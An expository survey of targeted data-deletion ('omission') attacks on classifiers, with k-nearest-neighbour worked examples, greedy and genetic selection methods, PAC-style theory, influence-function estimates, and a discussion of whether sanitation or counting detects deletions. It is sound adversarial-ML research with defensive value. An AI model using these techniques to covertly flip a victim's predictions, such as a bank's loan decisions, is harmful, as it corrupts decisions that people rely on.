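# Changing a classifier's prediction by deleting training data

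## The setting: one target input and a budget of deletions

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class. For example, it might classify emails as spam or legitimate, or loan applications as ones a bank should grant or refuse. In supervised machine learning, a training procedure called the learner derives the classification rule from a training set, a collection of examples that each pair an input with a label. A different training set can produce a different rule, and so a different prediction for a particular input.

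An omission attack uses only this dependence. The adversary picks one input, called the target input, whose prediction they want to change. They can delete training examples, up to a fixed number called the deletion budget, but they can't add or edit examples or alter the target input. The victim then retrains the learner from scratch on the remaining examples. For instance, a loan applicant who expects a refusal might want certain past loans deleted from the bank's records before the bank retrains its model.

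This problem comes up in several areas of research. Security researchers study it as a form of data poisoning. Data attribution researchers want to know which training examples a prediction depends on, and deleting examples is the natural way to test this. Machine unlearning researchers look for ways to remove a person's data from a trained model on request, and such requests give outsiders a legitimate way to delete training data.

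Let S be the training set, Lrn the learner and Lrn(S)(x) the prediction on the target x. The adversary with budget b deletes a set R of at most b examples from S, and succeeds if Lrn(S ∖ R)(x) differs from Lrn(S)(x).

### What the adversary touches, and what they know

Attacks on a classifier's answers fall into two families. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph so that the model misreads it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, and the input can be left unchanged. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, organises its taxonomy of attacks along these lines and uses the term "targeted poisoning" for attacks aimed at a few chosen inputs rather than at the model's overall accuracy. An omission attack fits that description, except that NIST's definition of data poisoning mentions inserting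 and modifying training samples but not removing them. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) does include removal.

Attacks also differ in how much the adversary knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the model. This black-box definition fits deletion poorly, because choosing what to delete requires some knowledge of the training data. In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) always let the adversary read the training set, and call an attack black-box when the adversary does not know the victim's specific learning method.

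### Five kinds of tampering

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) classifies poisoning adversaries by the operation they can perform. Each adversary has a budget b, and S′ is the training set after the attack. The order of the examples does not matter.

- Removing (Rem_b): the adversary takes out up to b examples, so S′ ⊆ S and |S′| ≥ |S| − b.
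- Adding (Add_b): the adversary puts in up to b examples of any kind, so S ⊆ S′ and |S′| ≤ |S| + b.
- Label-flipping (Flip_b): the inputs stay as they are, and up to b labels change.
- Replacing (Rep_b): the adversary swaps up to b examples for arbitrary others, so |S′| = |S|.
- Adding-or-removing (AddRem_b): the adversary may remove up to b examples and also add up to b, so |S ∩ S′| ≥ |S| − b and |S′ ∖ S| ≤ b.

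The adding-or-removing adversary can make any change the other adversaries can. To match b deletions, they delete the same examples and add nothing. A proof that no AddRem_b attack changes a prediction therefore also covers b deletions. Jia and colleagues' guarantees are of this kind. They measure tampering as max(|S|, |S′|) − |S ∩ S′|, which is at most b exactly when an AddRem_b attack can turn S into S′.

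An attack that relies on adding examples doesn't support this inference. If adding ten examples flips a prediction, we still don't know whether deleting ten, or even a thousand, would flip it. Deletions can only expose what the data already contain, while an added example can be anything, including a copy of the target with the wrong label, which Gao and colleagues add in their experiments on neural networks.

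Replacing examples or flipping their labels cannot always reproduce the effect of removing examples, because both keep the size of the training set fixed. For example, suppose a contrived learner answers "yes" when the training set has an even number of examples and "no" otherwise. Deleting one example changes its answer, but replacing any number of them does not. Gao and colleagues regard replacing examples as essentially as powerful as being able to add or remove them, which is reasonable for ordinary learners, but a guarantee stated only for flipped labels does not carry over to deletion.

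In experiments, changing a prediction takes far fewer examples when they are mislabelled than when they are deleted. *Datamodels* (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction, compared with an estimated 250 for deletion. Mislabelling an example pushes the model towards the wrong class, whereas deleting it only removes support for the right one. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) also found that relabelling needed a smaller subset than the other ways it compared of altering training points.

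### The best attack for a budget, and the smallest budget for an attack

One can look for the most damaging deletions within a fixed budget, or for the smallest budget that does a given amount of damage. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, define both versions for statistical studies in economics, where the worry is that a conclusion depends on a handful of data points. They measure the budget as a share of the data and the damage as the change in a result. In one study of microcredit in Mexico, they found that a single observation out of 16,500 determined the sign of the estimated effect on household profit.

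For a classifier the change in question is a different predicted class. The data support of a prediction is the smallest set of training examples whose removal changes it, and the deletion cost is the size of that set:

cost(x) = min { |R| : R ⊆ S and Lrn(S ∖ R)(x) ≠ Lrn(S)(x) }

An attack can succeed exactly when the budget is at least the deletion cost. The term data support comes from *Datamodels*, which counts the removals needed to make the model get the target wrong. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, pose the same problem for text classifiers, partly to help people contest decisions. For example, someone given a poor grade by an automated essay marker could point to the few dubious training examples behind it. They note that several distinct sets may each flip a prediction, so the data support need not be unique, although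 its size is. Gao and colleagues measure the deletion cost from the correct label, so it is zero when the prediction is already wrong, and they set it to infinity when no budget suffices.

Trying every set is infeasible for all but very small problems. Broderick and colleagues calculate that a dataset of 400 points has more than a billion subsets of four, so running a one-second analysis for each would take over 33 years. Practical methods test only a few promising sets, so they can give an upper bound on the number of deletions needed but not a lower bound. If retraining without a particular set of 40 examples flips the prediction, at most 40 deletions are needed, but if it doesn't, another set of 40 still might. Showing that more than 40 are needed requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every set of 40 at once.

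### A case with an exact answer

For one simple learner the deletion cost has a formula. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training set, finds the k stored examples closest to a new input, and returns the most common label among them. Take two classes, A and B, and an odd k, so that the vote cannot tie. The target currently gets A and the adversary wants B. Rank all training examples by their distance from the target, nearest first, and let r be the rank of the (k+1)/2-th example of class B, the one that would complete a majority. Then

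deletion cost = max(0, r − k).

Class B wins exactly when this decisive example is ranked k or better. Deleting an A example ahead of it moves it up one place. Deleting examples behind it has no effect, and deleting B examples works against the adversary. The decisive example must move up r − k places, and there are always enough A examples ahead of it to delete. The zero covers the case where B has already won the vote.

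Let k = 5, and suppose the nine nearest neighbours have the labels A A B A B A A A B, in order of distance. The five nearest give A a win by three votes to two. B needs a third vote to win, and the third B example is at rank 9, so moving it into the five nearest takes 9 − 5 = 4 deletions. Deleting the A examples at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6 leaves B B A A B as the five nearest, and B wins by three votes to two.

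Three deletions fail whichever examples the adversary picks. They can move the B example from rank 9 to rank 6 at best, which is one place too low to vote, so at most two of the five votes go to B. Deleting one of the B examples only makes the attack harder, because the next B is at rank 10 or beyond.

Deleting any four of the six A examples ahead of rank 9 changes the prediction to B, so this prediction has fifteen different data supports. Deleting more examples can undo the attack. If the adversary also removes the B example at rank 3, and rank 10 holds an A, the vote goes back to A.

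The formula also shows that each additional A example closer to the target than the decisive B example adds one deletion. If a is the number of such A examples, then r = a + (k+1)/2, and flipping the prediction takes a − (k−1)/2 deletions, in this case 6 − 2 = 4. Adding ten more A examples between ranks 5 and 9 raises the number of deletions to 14 but leaves the five nearest neighbours and their three-to-two vote unchanged. A unanimous vote can take fewer deletions to overturn. With A at ranks 1 to 5 and B at ranks 6, 7 and 8, three are enough. The closeness of the vote is therefore a poor guide to the number of deletions needed.

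The other adversaries get by with less on the original nine neighbours:

| Adversary | Smallest sufficient budget | One way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | 4 | Delete the A examples at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6 |
| Adding | 2 | Add two B examples at the target's own position |
| Label-flipping | 1 | Relabel the example at rank 1 as B |
| Replacing | 1 | Swap the example at rank 1 for a B example in the same place |
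| Adding-or-removing | 1 | Delete the example at rank 1 and add a B example there |

One addition is too few because it pushes the B example at rank 5 out of the vote. Gao and colleagues prove that the minimum number of replacements needed to change the prediction is half the winning margin, rounded up. If the training set held only two B examples, no deletions could give B a majority of five voters, but two additions would still work.

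A guarantee against the stronger adversary can understate how many deletions a prediction survives. In the example, the certificate of Jia and colleagues doesn't guarantee the prediction against even one change. That is correct, since one replacement flips the vote, but the prediction survives any three deletions. Gao and colleagues found the same gap on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They computed the robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers and found it much larger against removing training data than against adding or replacing it.

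Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, use an equivalent test that also handles more than two classes. It takes the k + m nearest neighbours, removes m with the leading label, and checks whether another label now leads. The smallest m that works is the number of deletions needed to change the prediction. Any larger m also works, so binary search can find it, in 8 checks for a budget of 180. They study insertion, where up to n unidentified training examples may have been planted, and ask whether the prediction would be the same without them. Answering this requires checking every removal of up to n examples, which is exactly Rem_n.

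The formula r − k is exact only when k stays fixed. Software often chooses k by cross-validation, trying candidate values on held-out parts of the training set. Deleting examples far from the target can then change k, which can in turn change the prediction.

### When training is random

Most modern training involves chance. A neural network usually starts from random weights and processes its data in random order, so two runs on the same training set can produce different predictions for the target. If the prediction changes after a deletion and retraining, the cause may be the deletion or the randomness of training.

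Even the nearest-neighbour vote can behave this way. Suppose the A example at rank 8 and the B example at rank 9 are equally far from the target, and the program orders them by a coin toss. Deleting the A examples at ranks 1, 2 and 4 then flips the prediction only if the B example wins the toss. Three deletions are enough on half of the runs and the rest require four, so an adversary who wants certainty must delete four examples. Jia and colleagues remove the ambiguity by ranking tied examples according to a hash, a fixed code computed from each example's contents.

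The damage an adversary can do depends on whether it knows the random seed s, which determines all of the learner's random choices. The default adversary of Gao and colleagues knows s and can tailor the tampering to it, so the loss it inflicts is the maximum error of Lrn_s(S′) on the target over all permitted S′. Their weak adversary must choose S′ before the seed is drawn, so it can only maximise the error averaged over seeds. If a learner draws 50 of its 10,000 examples at random and trains only on those, four deletions chosen without knowing the seed have at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting any of the 50. An adversary that knows the seed can aim all four at them. Gao and colleagues use this kind of subsampling in their theorems about which budgets a learner can withstand. A guarantee against an adversary that knows the seed also holds against one that doesn't, but an attack that works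 only for a known seed may fail on the next training run.

Researchers define a flip differently. Barash and colleagues require the retrained model to misclassify the target consistently. *Datamodels* averages over training runs and counts the target as misclassified when its expected margin, the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the strongest rival, falls below zero. This average can be negative even when most of the models classify the target correctly. If nine runs give a margin of +1 and the tenth gives −11, the mean is −0.2, and the target counts as flipped. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting the whole distribution of outputs instead, and identify training examples that change the distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean.

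Another option is to hold the randomness fixed. *MAGIC* (2025) considers how one specific trained model would have turned out on different data, and notes that averaging the answers over many seeds answers the usual question about the learner in general. The answer for a single model is useful to an adversary only if the victim will reuse the seed. Randomness also affects the scores that might guide the choice of deletions. *f-INE* (2025) compared three common methods of estimating influence, the change in a model's output when a training example is removed, and found that their scores shifted when the data came in a different order. In one comparison, the same example got a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came late.

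Only some of this disagreement is estimation error. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) argues that influence has a definite value only once the intervention and the training process that follows it are specified, whether that process is full retraining or a small update to the existing model. Two exact rankings of the same examples can therefore differ without either being wrong. Likewise, the number of deletions needed to change the prediction means something different when it is obtained by retraining over many fresh seeds than when it is obtained by updating a single finished model.

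## Omission attacks: three ways to choose what to delete

The omission attack first appeared at a workshop in New York in February 2020. *Learner-Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks* (2020) describes it as a poisoning attack that is simpler to carry out and analyse than those that also add or modify data. Most poisoning attacks exploit one learner and fail against others, but this one worked against a variety of learners while deleting fairly few examples. In 2021 Barash and colleagues published a fuller account with a theorem and experiments on neural networks and simpler learners.

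Their adversary wants the victim's retrained model to misclassify the target while its accuracy on everything else barely changes, so that a routine accuracy check doesn't reveal the attack. Keeping accuracy nearly unchanged is easy. One extra mistake in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, and deleting 20 of 400 training examples leaves 95 per cent of the data. Barash and colleagues report negligible changes in accuracy throughout.

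### Choosing the examples

The simplest method deletes the target's neighbours. The adversary ranks the training examples by distance from the target, skips those that already have the desired class, and deletes the nearest of the rest until the budget runs out. This requires a measure of distance but no training.

The greedy method tests each deletion by retraining. It works as follows:

1. For each example in the training set, train a model without it and record the probability that this model gives to the target's current label.
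2. Delete the example whose absence lowers that probability most.
3. Repeat on the smaller training set until the budget runs out.

With 400 examples and a budget of 20 deletions, the greedy method retrains the classifier 400 times in the first round, 399 times in the second and 381 times in the last, for a total of 7,810. In general, n examples and b deletions take nb − b(b − 1)/2 retrainings. Testing every possible set of 20 would take roughly 3 × 10³³, but the greedy method is still only practical when training is quick. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a budget of 223, it would need about 11 million retrainings, or 21 years at one minute each. Influence estimates, the subject of the next section, replace most of this retraining with a calculation.

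The third method is a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate deletion sets and scores each by how much the probability of the current label falls when the model is retrained without that set. (The printed scoring formula trains the model on the candidate set, but it should train on the examples left after removing that set.) The algorithm keeps the best sets, combines them into new ones with some random changes, and repeats the cycle. A population of 100 sets over 80 generations would take 8,000 retrainings, about as many as the greedy method. Because the algorithm scores whole sets, it can find examples that matter only in combination.

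The greedy method can miss such combinations. In the five-nearest-neighbour example from the previous section, the labels nearest the target were A A B A B A A A B, so A has three of the five votes. We treat the share of the vote as the probability. If the adversary deletes one of the A examples among the five nearest, the A at rank 6 moves up and A still has three votes. Deleting a second and third A doesn't change the vote either, but deleting a fourth changes the prediction to B. With 400 training examples, 398 of the possible first deletions leave the vote unchanged, and deleting either of the other two, the B examples at ranks 3 and 5, gives A a fourth vote. The greedy method therefore ranks the useful deletions no higher than deleting the example farthest from the target.

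The genetic algorithm also does poorly here, because a set with three useful deletions scores no better than a set with none. But deleting the four nearest A examples flips the prediction, and no smaller set does.

The other methods work better on other learners. Logistic regression, for example, computes a probability from a weighted sum of the input's features, and almost every training example shifts the weights a little. The greedy method can therefore compare deletions by their effect on the probability from the first round. Distance from the target is a less reliable way to choose deletions, since a distant example can have a large effect on the weights.

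The methods also differ in what the adversary has to know. The nearest-neighbour method doesn't use a model, so it works the same way whether or not the adversary knows the victim's learner. The greedy and genetic methods require retraining. A white-box adversary can retrain the victim's own learner, but a black-box adversary has to train a surrogate model in its place and hope that the same deletions also work on the victim's model.

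### How often the attacks succeed

Barash and colleagues cap the number of deletions at the square root of the training set's size. Their MNIST and synthetic datasets have 400 examples each, so the cap is 20 deletions, or 5 per cent of the data. For 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, it is 50, or 2 per cent.

White-box attacks succeeded on 80 per cent of targets on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. They succeeded every time on MNIST with a small neural network, and 58 to 99 per cent of the time on synthetic data. Black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 14 to 25 per cent of the time. The 2020 claim that the attack succeeds regardless of the learner is therefore too strong for images and neural networks, at least with these budgets.

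If an attack with a budget of 20 deletions flips 58 per cent of targets, then at least 58 per cent of them can be flipped with 20 or fewer deletions. The attack's failures don't show that the other targets need more than 20. The average success rate also doesn't show how targets differ. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) examines such differences for an attack that alters training images, plotting a separate success rate for each of 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10.

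The main weakness of the experiments is that Barash and colleagues report no control with random deletions. Some targets lie so close to the boundary between two classes that removing almost any 20 examples, or just retraining with a new random seed, would change the prediction. Requiring the retrained model to misclassify the target consistently rules out some of these chance results, but it doesn't show that the choice of examples mattered. Testing that would require deleting the same number of random examples and comparing the results. A success rate of 100 per cent is hard to attribute to chance, but the black-box rates of 14 to 25 per cent are much weaker evidence that the choice mattered.

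The small training sets are another limitation. Full MNIST has 150 times as many training images as the attacked version, so each image in the smaller set carries more weight. It isn't safe to extrapolate from small sets to large ones. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested attacks that alter images, keeping the altered share at 1 per cent. As the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000, one attack's success rate fell from 100 to 26 per cent, while another's rose from 46 to 78 per cent.

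A square-root budget may still be dangerous on a larger dataset. *Datamodels* estimates that 250 well-chosen deletions are enough to flip half of the CIFAR-10 test images, and the square-root rule would allow 223 deletions there. It is unclear whether any of the three methods could find the right 223, since greedy search takes a lot of computation and distance is a weak guide to which examples to delete.

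### The comparison with attacks that alter images

Barash and colleagues report better black-box results than those in the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues. In the benchmark, the victim takes a network already trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The victim freezes this network and trains only a final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The adversary can alter 25 of these images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and prepares them on one network before testing them on two others.

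Among the attacks that leave the target unaltered, *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) had the best black-box result, at 8.5 per cent. It alters images so that they surround the target in the network's internal representation. The method reached 85 per cent when the victim used the same network that the adversary had used to prepare the images.

| | Omission attack | Image-altering benchmark |
|---|---|---|
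| Training images | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Budget | Up to 50 deletions | 25 altered images |
| What counts as success | Any wrong class | One wrong class chosen in advance |
| Black-box success | 14 to 25 per cent | 8.5 per cent for *Bullseye Polytope* |

The two success rates measure different things, and the omission attack has up to twice the budget. A larger budget matters for the stronger image-altering attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed 50 altered images, two attacks prepared on several networks reached 19.5 and 22 per cent, well within the range of the omission results. Simpler versions of those two attacks, prepared on a single network, stayed at 7 and 8 per cent.

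The definition of success matters even more. Making a model choose one particular wrong class is harder than making it choose any of the nine. Even without an attack, the models in the benchmark misclassify 20 to 25 per cent of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, the models would predict any given wrong class for only 2 or 3 per cent of images. Chance therefore produces far more successes when any misclassification counts. Even if every target starts out correctly classified, models this inaccurate will classify many images differently from one training run to the next.

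None of this makes omission weaker than altering images. An adversary who can only delete data is more constrained than one who can alter images, so a similar success rate would be notable. Establishing it would require testing both attacks with the same targets, victims, budget and definition of success, and including a random-deletion control.

### What the theorem guarantees

Barash and colleagues also prove that, given suitable data, an omission attack succeeds with high probability against a broad class of learners. They use a simplified version of agnostic PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In the standard version, the learner picks a rule from a fixed class. Given enough examples from any distribution, it must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in the class.

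The attack exploits this guarantee. Suppose the learner currently predicts A for the target, and a second distribution matches the real one except near the target, where some probability mass has moved from label A to label B. A learner that does well on every distribution should predict B near the target when trained on a sample from the second one. If the adversary can delete examples until the rest resemble such a sample, the learner will wrongly predict B for the target.

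Deletion can't create B examples, so the theorem requires that there already be enough of them near the target. It doesn't limit the number of deletions, which can be very large. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, of which 400 near the target have label A and 100 have label B. If all 500 had label B, then B examples near the target would make up 5 per cent of the data. The adversary has only 100 of them, which is 5 per cent of 2,000. To match that distribution, it has to keep 2,000 examples and delete the other 8,000, most of which are not near the target.

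The adversary could make fewer deletions by removing only the 400 nearby A examples. The 100 B examples then make up about 1 per cent of the remaining data, so a rule that answers A throughout the neighbourhood has an error rate about one percentage point higher than a rule that answers B there. If ε is 2 per cent, the guarantee still allows the learner to answer A. Both approaches require far more than the 100 deletions that the square-root rule permits.

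The same reasoning gives a rough minimum number of deletions for any attack that relies only on the PAC guarantee. To rule out the answer A, the B examples near the target must outnumber the A examples by more than ε times the size of the remaining training set. If there are initially at least as many A examples as B examples, the adversary must delete at least about εn examples. With n = 10,000 and ε = 5 per cent, that is at least 476.

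A larger training set allows a smaller ε, but for a guarantee that covers every distribution, ε can't be much smaller than √(d/n), where d measures how rich the class of rules is. The number of deletions is then at least on the order of √(dn), which for all but the simplest classes is well above the √n used in the experiments. Real learners' predictions often change after far fewer deletions, but the PAC guarantee doesn't imply that they will.

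The argument also depends on the class of rules. A learner whose only rule is "always predict A" trivially meets the standard definition, since its rule is the best in a class of one, and no deletion will change its prediction. A very flexible learner might predict B all around the target and still predict A at the target, which would hardly affect its error rate because that is an average over many inputs. The class must therefore be rich enough to allow B near the target, but its rules must not predict B all around the target and A at it. One part of the theorem is also a bound that would hold even if the adversary deleted nothing, so it adds no support for the attack.

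The theorem gives good reason to expect that learning well won't protect a classifier when the data near the target are mixed. The experiments provide the evidence that a few dozen deletions can be enough to change the prediction.

### Whether cleaning the data can reveal a deletion

Victims often screen a training set for suspicious examples before using it, a practice called data sanitation. Barash and colleagues argue that omission attacks evade this screening because every remaining example is genuine and keeps its original label.

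Methods that inspect training examples one by one can remove suspicious examples, but they can't restore missing ones. *SAGE* (2026), a recent method for cleaning poisoned data, still describes poisoning as the injection of malicious examples, and the three attacks it covers all alter images.

Cleaning the data might even help the adversary. The Deep k-NN defence compares each example with its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation and discards it if their labels disagree. Tests in *Bullseye Polytope* found that this defence needs a larger neighbourhood to stop the paper's attack fully, and then discards more clean examples. After an omission attack, the surviving A examples near the target may be surrounded by B examples. Such a filter could then discard them too, pushing the prediction further towards B.

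But Barash and colleagues point out that a victim who knows how many examples the dataset should have can easily detect the attack by counting them. This is far simpler than looking for subtly altered images, and an adversary who can only delete can't add examples to restore the count. For a standard dataset such as MNIST, whose size is public, the victim can also download a fresh copy. The count alone doesn't show which examples are missing or what the target is, but a victim who keeps a list of the original examples can at least identify the missing ones.

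Counting is less useful when a dataset changes all the time. A bank's loan records grow every day and shrink as old records expire, so there is no correct total to compare with. Datasets collected from the web have a similar problem, because images disappear when sites close. *SAGE* cites research showing that an adversary could have controlled 0.01 per cent of a dataset such as LAION-400M, which indexes about 400 million images, by buying expired web domains. That is some 40,000 images, or twice the square root of the dataset's size. The new owner could tamper with the images or leave them offline, and the victim would struggle to tell deliberate omission from ordinary decay. However, the images on domains for sale are unlikely to be those that matter for a chosen target, so the effective budget would be much smaller.

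Deletion therefore escapes sanitation filters that examine the remaining data, but a victim with good records of a fixed dataset can easily detect the attack.

### Later attacks that only remove information

Few researchers have followed up on omission attacks, and no independent replication of the 2020 or 2021 experiments seems to have appeared.

The closest later work concerns federated learning, where many devices or organisations, called clients, train on their own data and send model updates to a central server, which averages them into a shared model. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary who controls part of the network and blocks some updates. This adversary removes whole updates rather than single examples and targets an entire class rather than one input, but still does not add or alter anything.

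To choose which clients to block, the adversary measures how much the shared model improves on the target class in each round. Encryption hides the individual updates but not who took part, so the adversary credits every participant with the round's improvement. Clients who hold many examples of the target class tend to take part in the rounds with the largest gains, so their average credit rises over time. After about 30 rounds, the adversary starts to block the clients with the highest averages.

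Severi and colleagues compare targeted removal with random removal, a control that the omission experiments lack. They trained a text classifier on data from 60 clients, 15 of which held examples of the target class. Without an attack, the model's accuracy on that class was 53 per cent. It fell to 6 per cent when the adversary blocked five clients chosen by observing encrypted traffic, but was 54 per cent when five random clients were blocked, so the choice of clients clearly accounts for the damage in this case. The effect was much weaker on handwritten digits. Blocking five clients chosen in the same way lowered accuracy only from 80 to 78 per cent, because the adversary often picked clients without examples of the target class. An adversary who knew from the start which clients had such examples lowered it to 66 per cent by blocking five of them. Across the experiments with encrypted traffic,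 overall accuracy fell by about 1 per cent on average.

Their results also bear on the sanitation argument. Clipping, a common defence against malicious updates, limits how far any single update can move the model, but it has no effect on updates that never reach the server. On the digits task, with clipping in place and updates visible to the adversary, blocking seven clients still reduced accuracy on the target class from 80 to 59 per cent.

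In Severi and colleagues' own defence, the server uses the adversary's method to identify the clients that help most with the target class, then requests updates from them more often to make up for the loss. In one text experiment, the attack cut accuracy on the class from 87 to 17 per cent, and the defence raised it to 96 per cent.

This works only if the server knows which class to protect, has examples of that class to measure progress on, and can still communicate with some of the helpful clients. The victim of an omission attack on a single input usually doesn't know which input is the target. Giving extra weight to the surviving A examples near one input might protect that input, but the victim can't do this for every input at once.

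## Predicting the effect of a deletion without retraining

Testing every possible set of deletions takes too long. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that a closely related problem is NP-hard even for linear regression. That problem is to choose which examples to drop so that the model fits the rest as well as possible. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly. The proof doesn't cover the adversary's problem, which concerns the prediction on a fixed target, but it suggests that a fast exact method for all cases is unlikely.

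Most practical methods therefore train the model once on all the data and estimate from it what each deletion would do.

### From a small change in weight to an influence score

The standard estimate is the influence function. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning.

Each training example i has a weight w_i, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. Training finds the parameters θ that minimise the weighted total loss Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ), where ℓ_i measures how badly the model fits example i. Let θ̂ be the parameters found when all the weights are 1. Deleting example i lowers w_i from 1 to 0. The influence function gives the effect of a tiny change in w_i, and we estimate the effect of the deletion by assuming that the full change has a proportional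 effect.

At the minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero:

Σ_j w_j ∇ℓ_j(θ̂(w)) = 0

This holds for all weights near 1, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to w_i is also zero. With all the weights at 1, that gives

∇ℓ_i(θ̂) + H · dθ̂/dw_i = 0, and so dθ̂/dw_i = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂).

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Deleting the example changes w_i by −1, so the parameters should shift by about +H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂).

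The adversary wants to know what this shift does to the target's margin m, the score for the current class minus the score for its strongest rival. By the chain rule, the margin should fall by about

v_i = −∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂).

The gradient ∇ℓ_i describes how example i influences the parameters. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ converts this influence into a change in the parameters, and multiplying by ∇m converts that into a change at the target. A positive score v_i means that deleting the example should bring the target's prediction closer to flipping.

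The adversary can compute H⁻¹∇m once and then take one dot product per training example. For CIFAR-10, this requires solving one system of equations and taking 50,000 dot products, whereas the greedy method of the previous section needed 11 million retrainings. A black-box adversary can do the same calculation on a surrogate model.

Difficult examples tend to have the most influence on a classifier. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) finds that an example's average influence on the parameters falls as its distance from the decision boundary grows. At the same distance, misclassified examples have more influence than correctly classified ones. Influence on the parameters can differ from influence on one target, so the adversary still needs the factor ∇m.

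The derivation assumes the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction around it. Neural networks usually violate this assumption, and Hu and colleagues warn that even the scores of single examples can be badly wrong for these models.

### Adding up scores to predict a flip

If deletions acted independently, deleting a set would lower the margin by the sum of its members' scores. The best set of a given size would contain the examples with the highest scores, and the prediction would flip once their sum exceeded the margin. For example, with a margin of 1 and top scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15, flipping the prediction would take four deletions.

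Broderick and colleagues use this ranking to test economic findings. They sort the data points by score, select enough of them to overturn the conclusion according to the scores, and rerun the analysis without them. If the conclusion changes, that many deletions are enough, even if the scores were rough.

In the Oregon Medicaid study, a large randomised trial of public health insurance, removing less than 1 per cent of the data could reverse the sign of the estimated effect on some health outcomes. Other results withstood the removal of 5 or even 10 per cent. Results were fragile where the estimated effect was small compared with the noise in the data, even without gross outliers or a wrong model. Similarly, a classifier's prediction for a target example is fragile when its margin is small compared with the spread of the influence scores.

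Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well summed scores predict the effect of removing groups of examples. The predicted and actual effects correlated well, even when the errors were large, but their theoretical analysis shows that this correlation arises only under certain conditions. The correlation is also of limited use to an adversary, who wants the most damaging group rather than an average one and needs to know whether removing it will flip the prediction.

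### Leverage

Linear regression makes the errors easy to study, because the true effect of a deletion has a formula. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's features, and the learner minimises the squared errors. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. The leverage of an example with features x_i is

h_i = x_iᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x_i,

a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example pulls the fit towards its own label. Deleting the example changes the target's fitted value by exactly its influence score divided by 1 − h_i. At a leverage of 0.5 the influence score is half the true effect, and at 0.9 it is a tenth.

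The influence score underestimates how far the parameters move when an example is deleted, because it uses the Hessian of the full training set. Deleting the example also removes its contribution to the Hessian, so the loss curves less sharply and the parameters move further.

In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.001 and the correction hardly matters. With 512 parameters and 1,600 examples, the average is 0.32, and influence scores typically understate the effect by about a third.

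Uneven leverage also distorts the influence ranking. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, removing the data point with the highest leverage changes the prediction most, even though another point has the highest influence score. They prove that whenever certain pairs of data points differ in leverage, there are labels for which the influence ranking picks the wrong point, even for a single deletion.

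### Amplification and cancellation

In linear regression, dividing an example's score by 1 − h gives the exact effect of deleting that example alone. Adding up these effects can still badly mispredict the effect of deleting several examples together. For example, suppose a regression has one feature, no intercept and four training examples, two of them identical. The target's feature value is 1, so its fitted value equals the slope, 0.9. The classifier predicts A when the fitted value is positive and B when it is negative.

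| Training example | Feature | Label | Leverage | Influence score | True fall when deleted alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two copies | 2 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| P | 1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Q | 1 | −2.9 | 0.1 | −0.38 | −0.42 |

To flip the prediction, the adversary has to lower the fitted value by more than 0.9. Deleting both copies lowers the slope by 1.0, from 0.9 to −0.1, and the classifier then predicts B. The smallest set of deletions that flips the prediction therefore has two points. Adding up the effects of single deletions would wrongly suggest that no such set exists, because the positive influence scores total only 0.38 and the exact effects of deleting each point alone total 0.53.

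As long as one copy remains, it holds the line near its old position. Once both are gone, only P and Q determine the slope, and Q outweighs P. Hu and colleagues call this effect amplification. For c identical copies, each with leverage h, they prove that

effect of deleting all c copies ÷ effect of deleting one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch).

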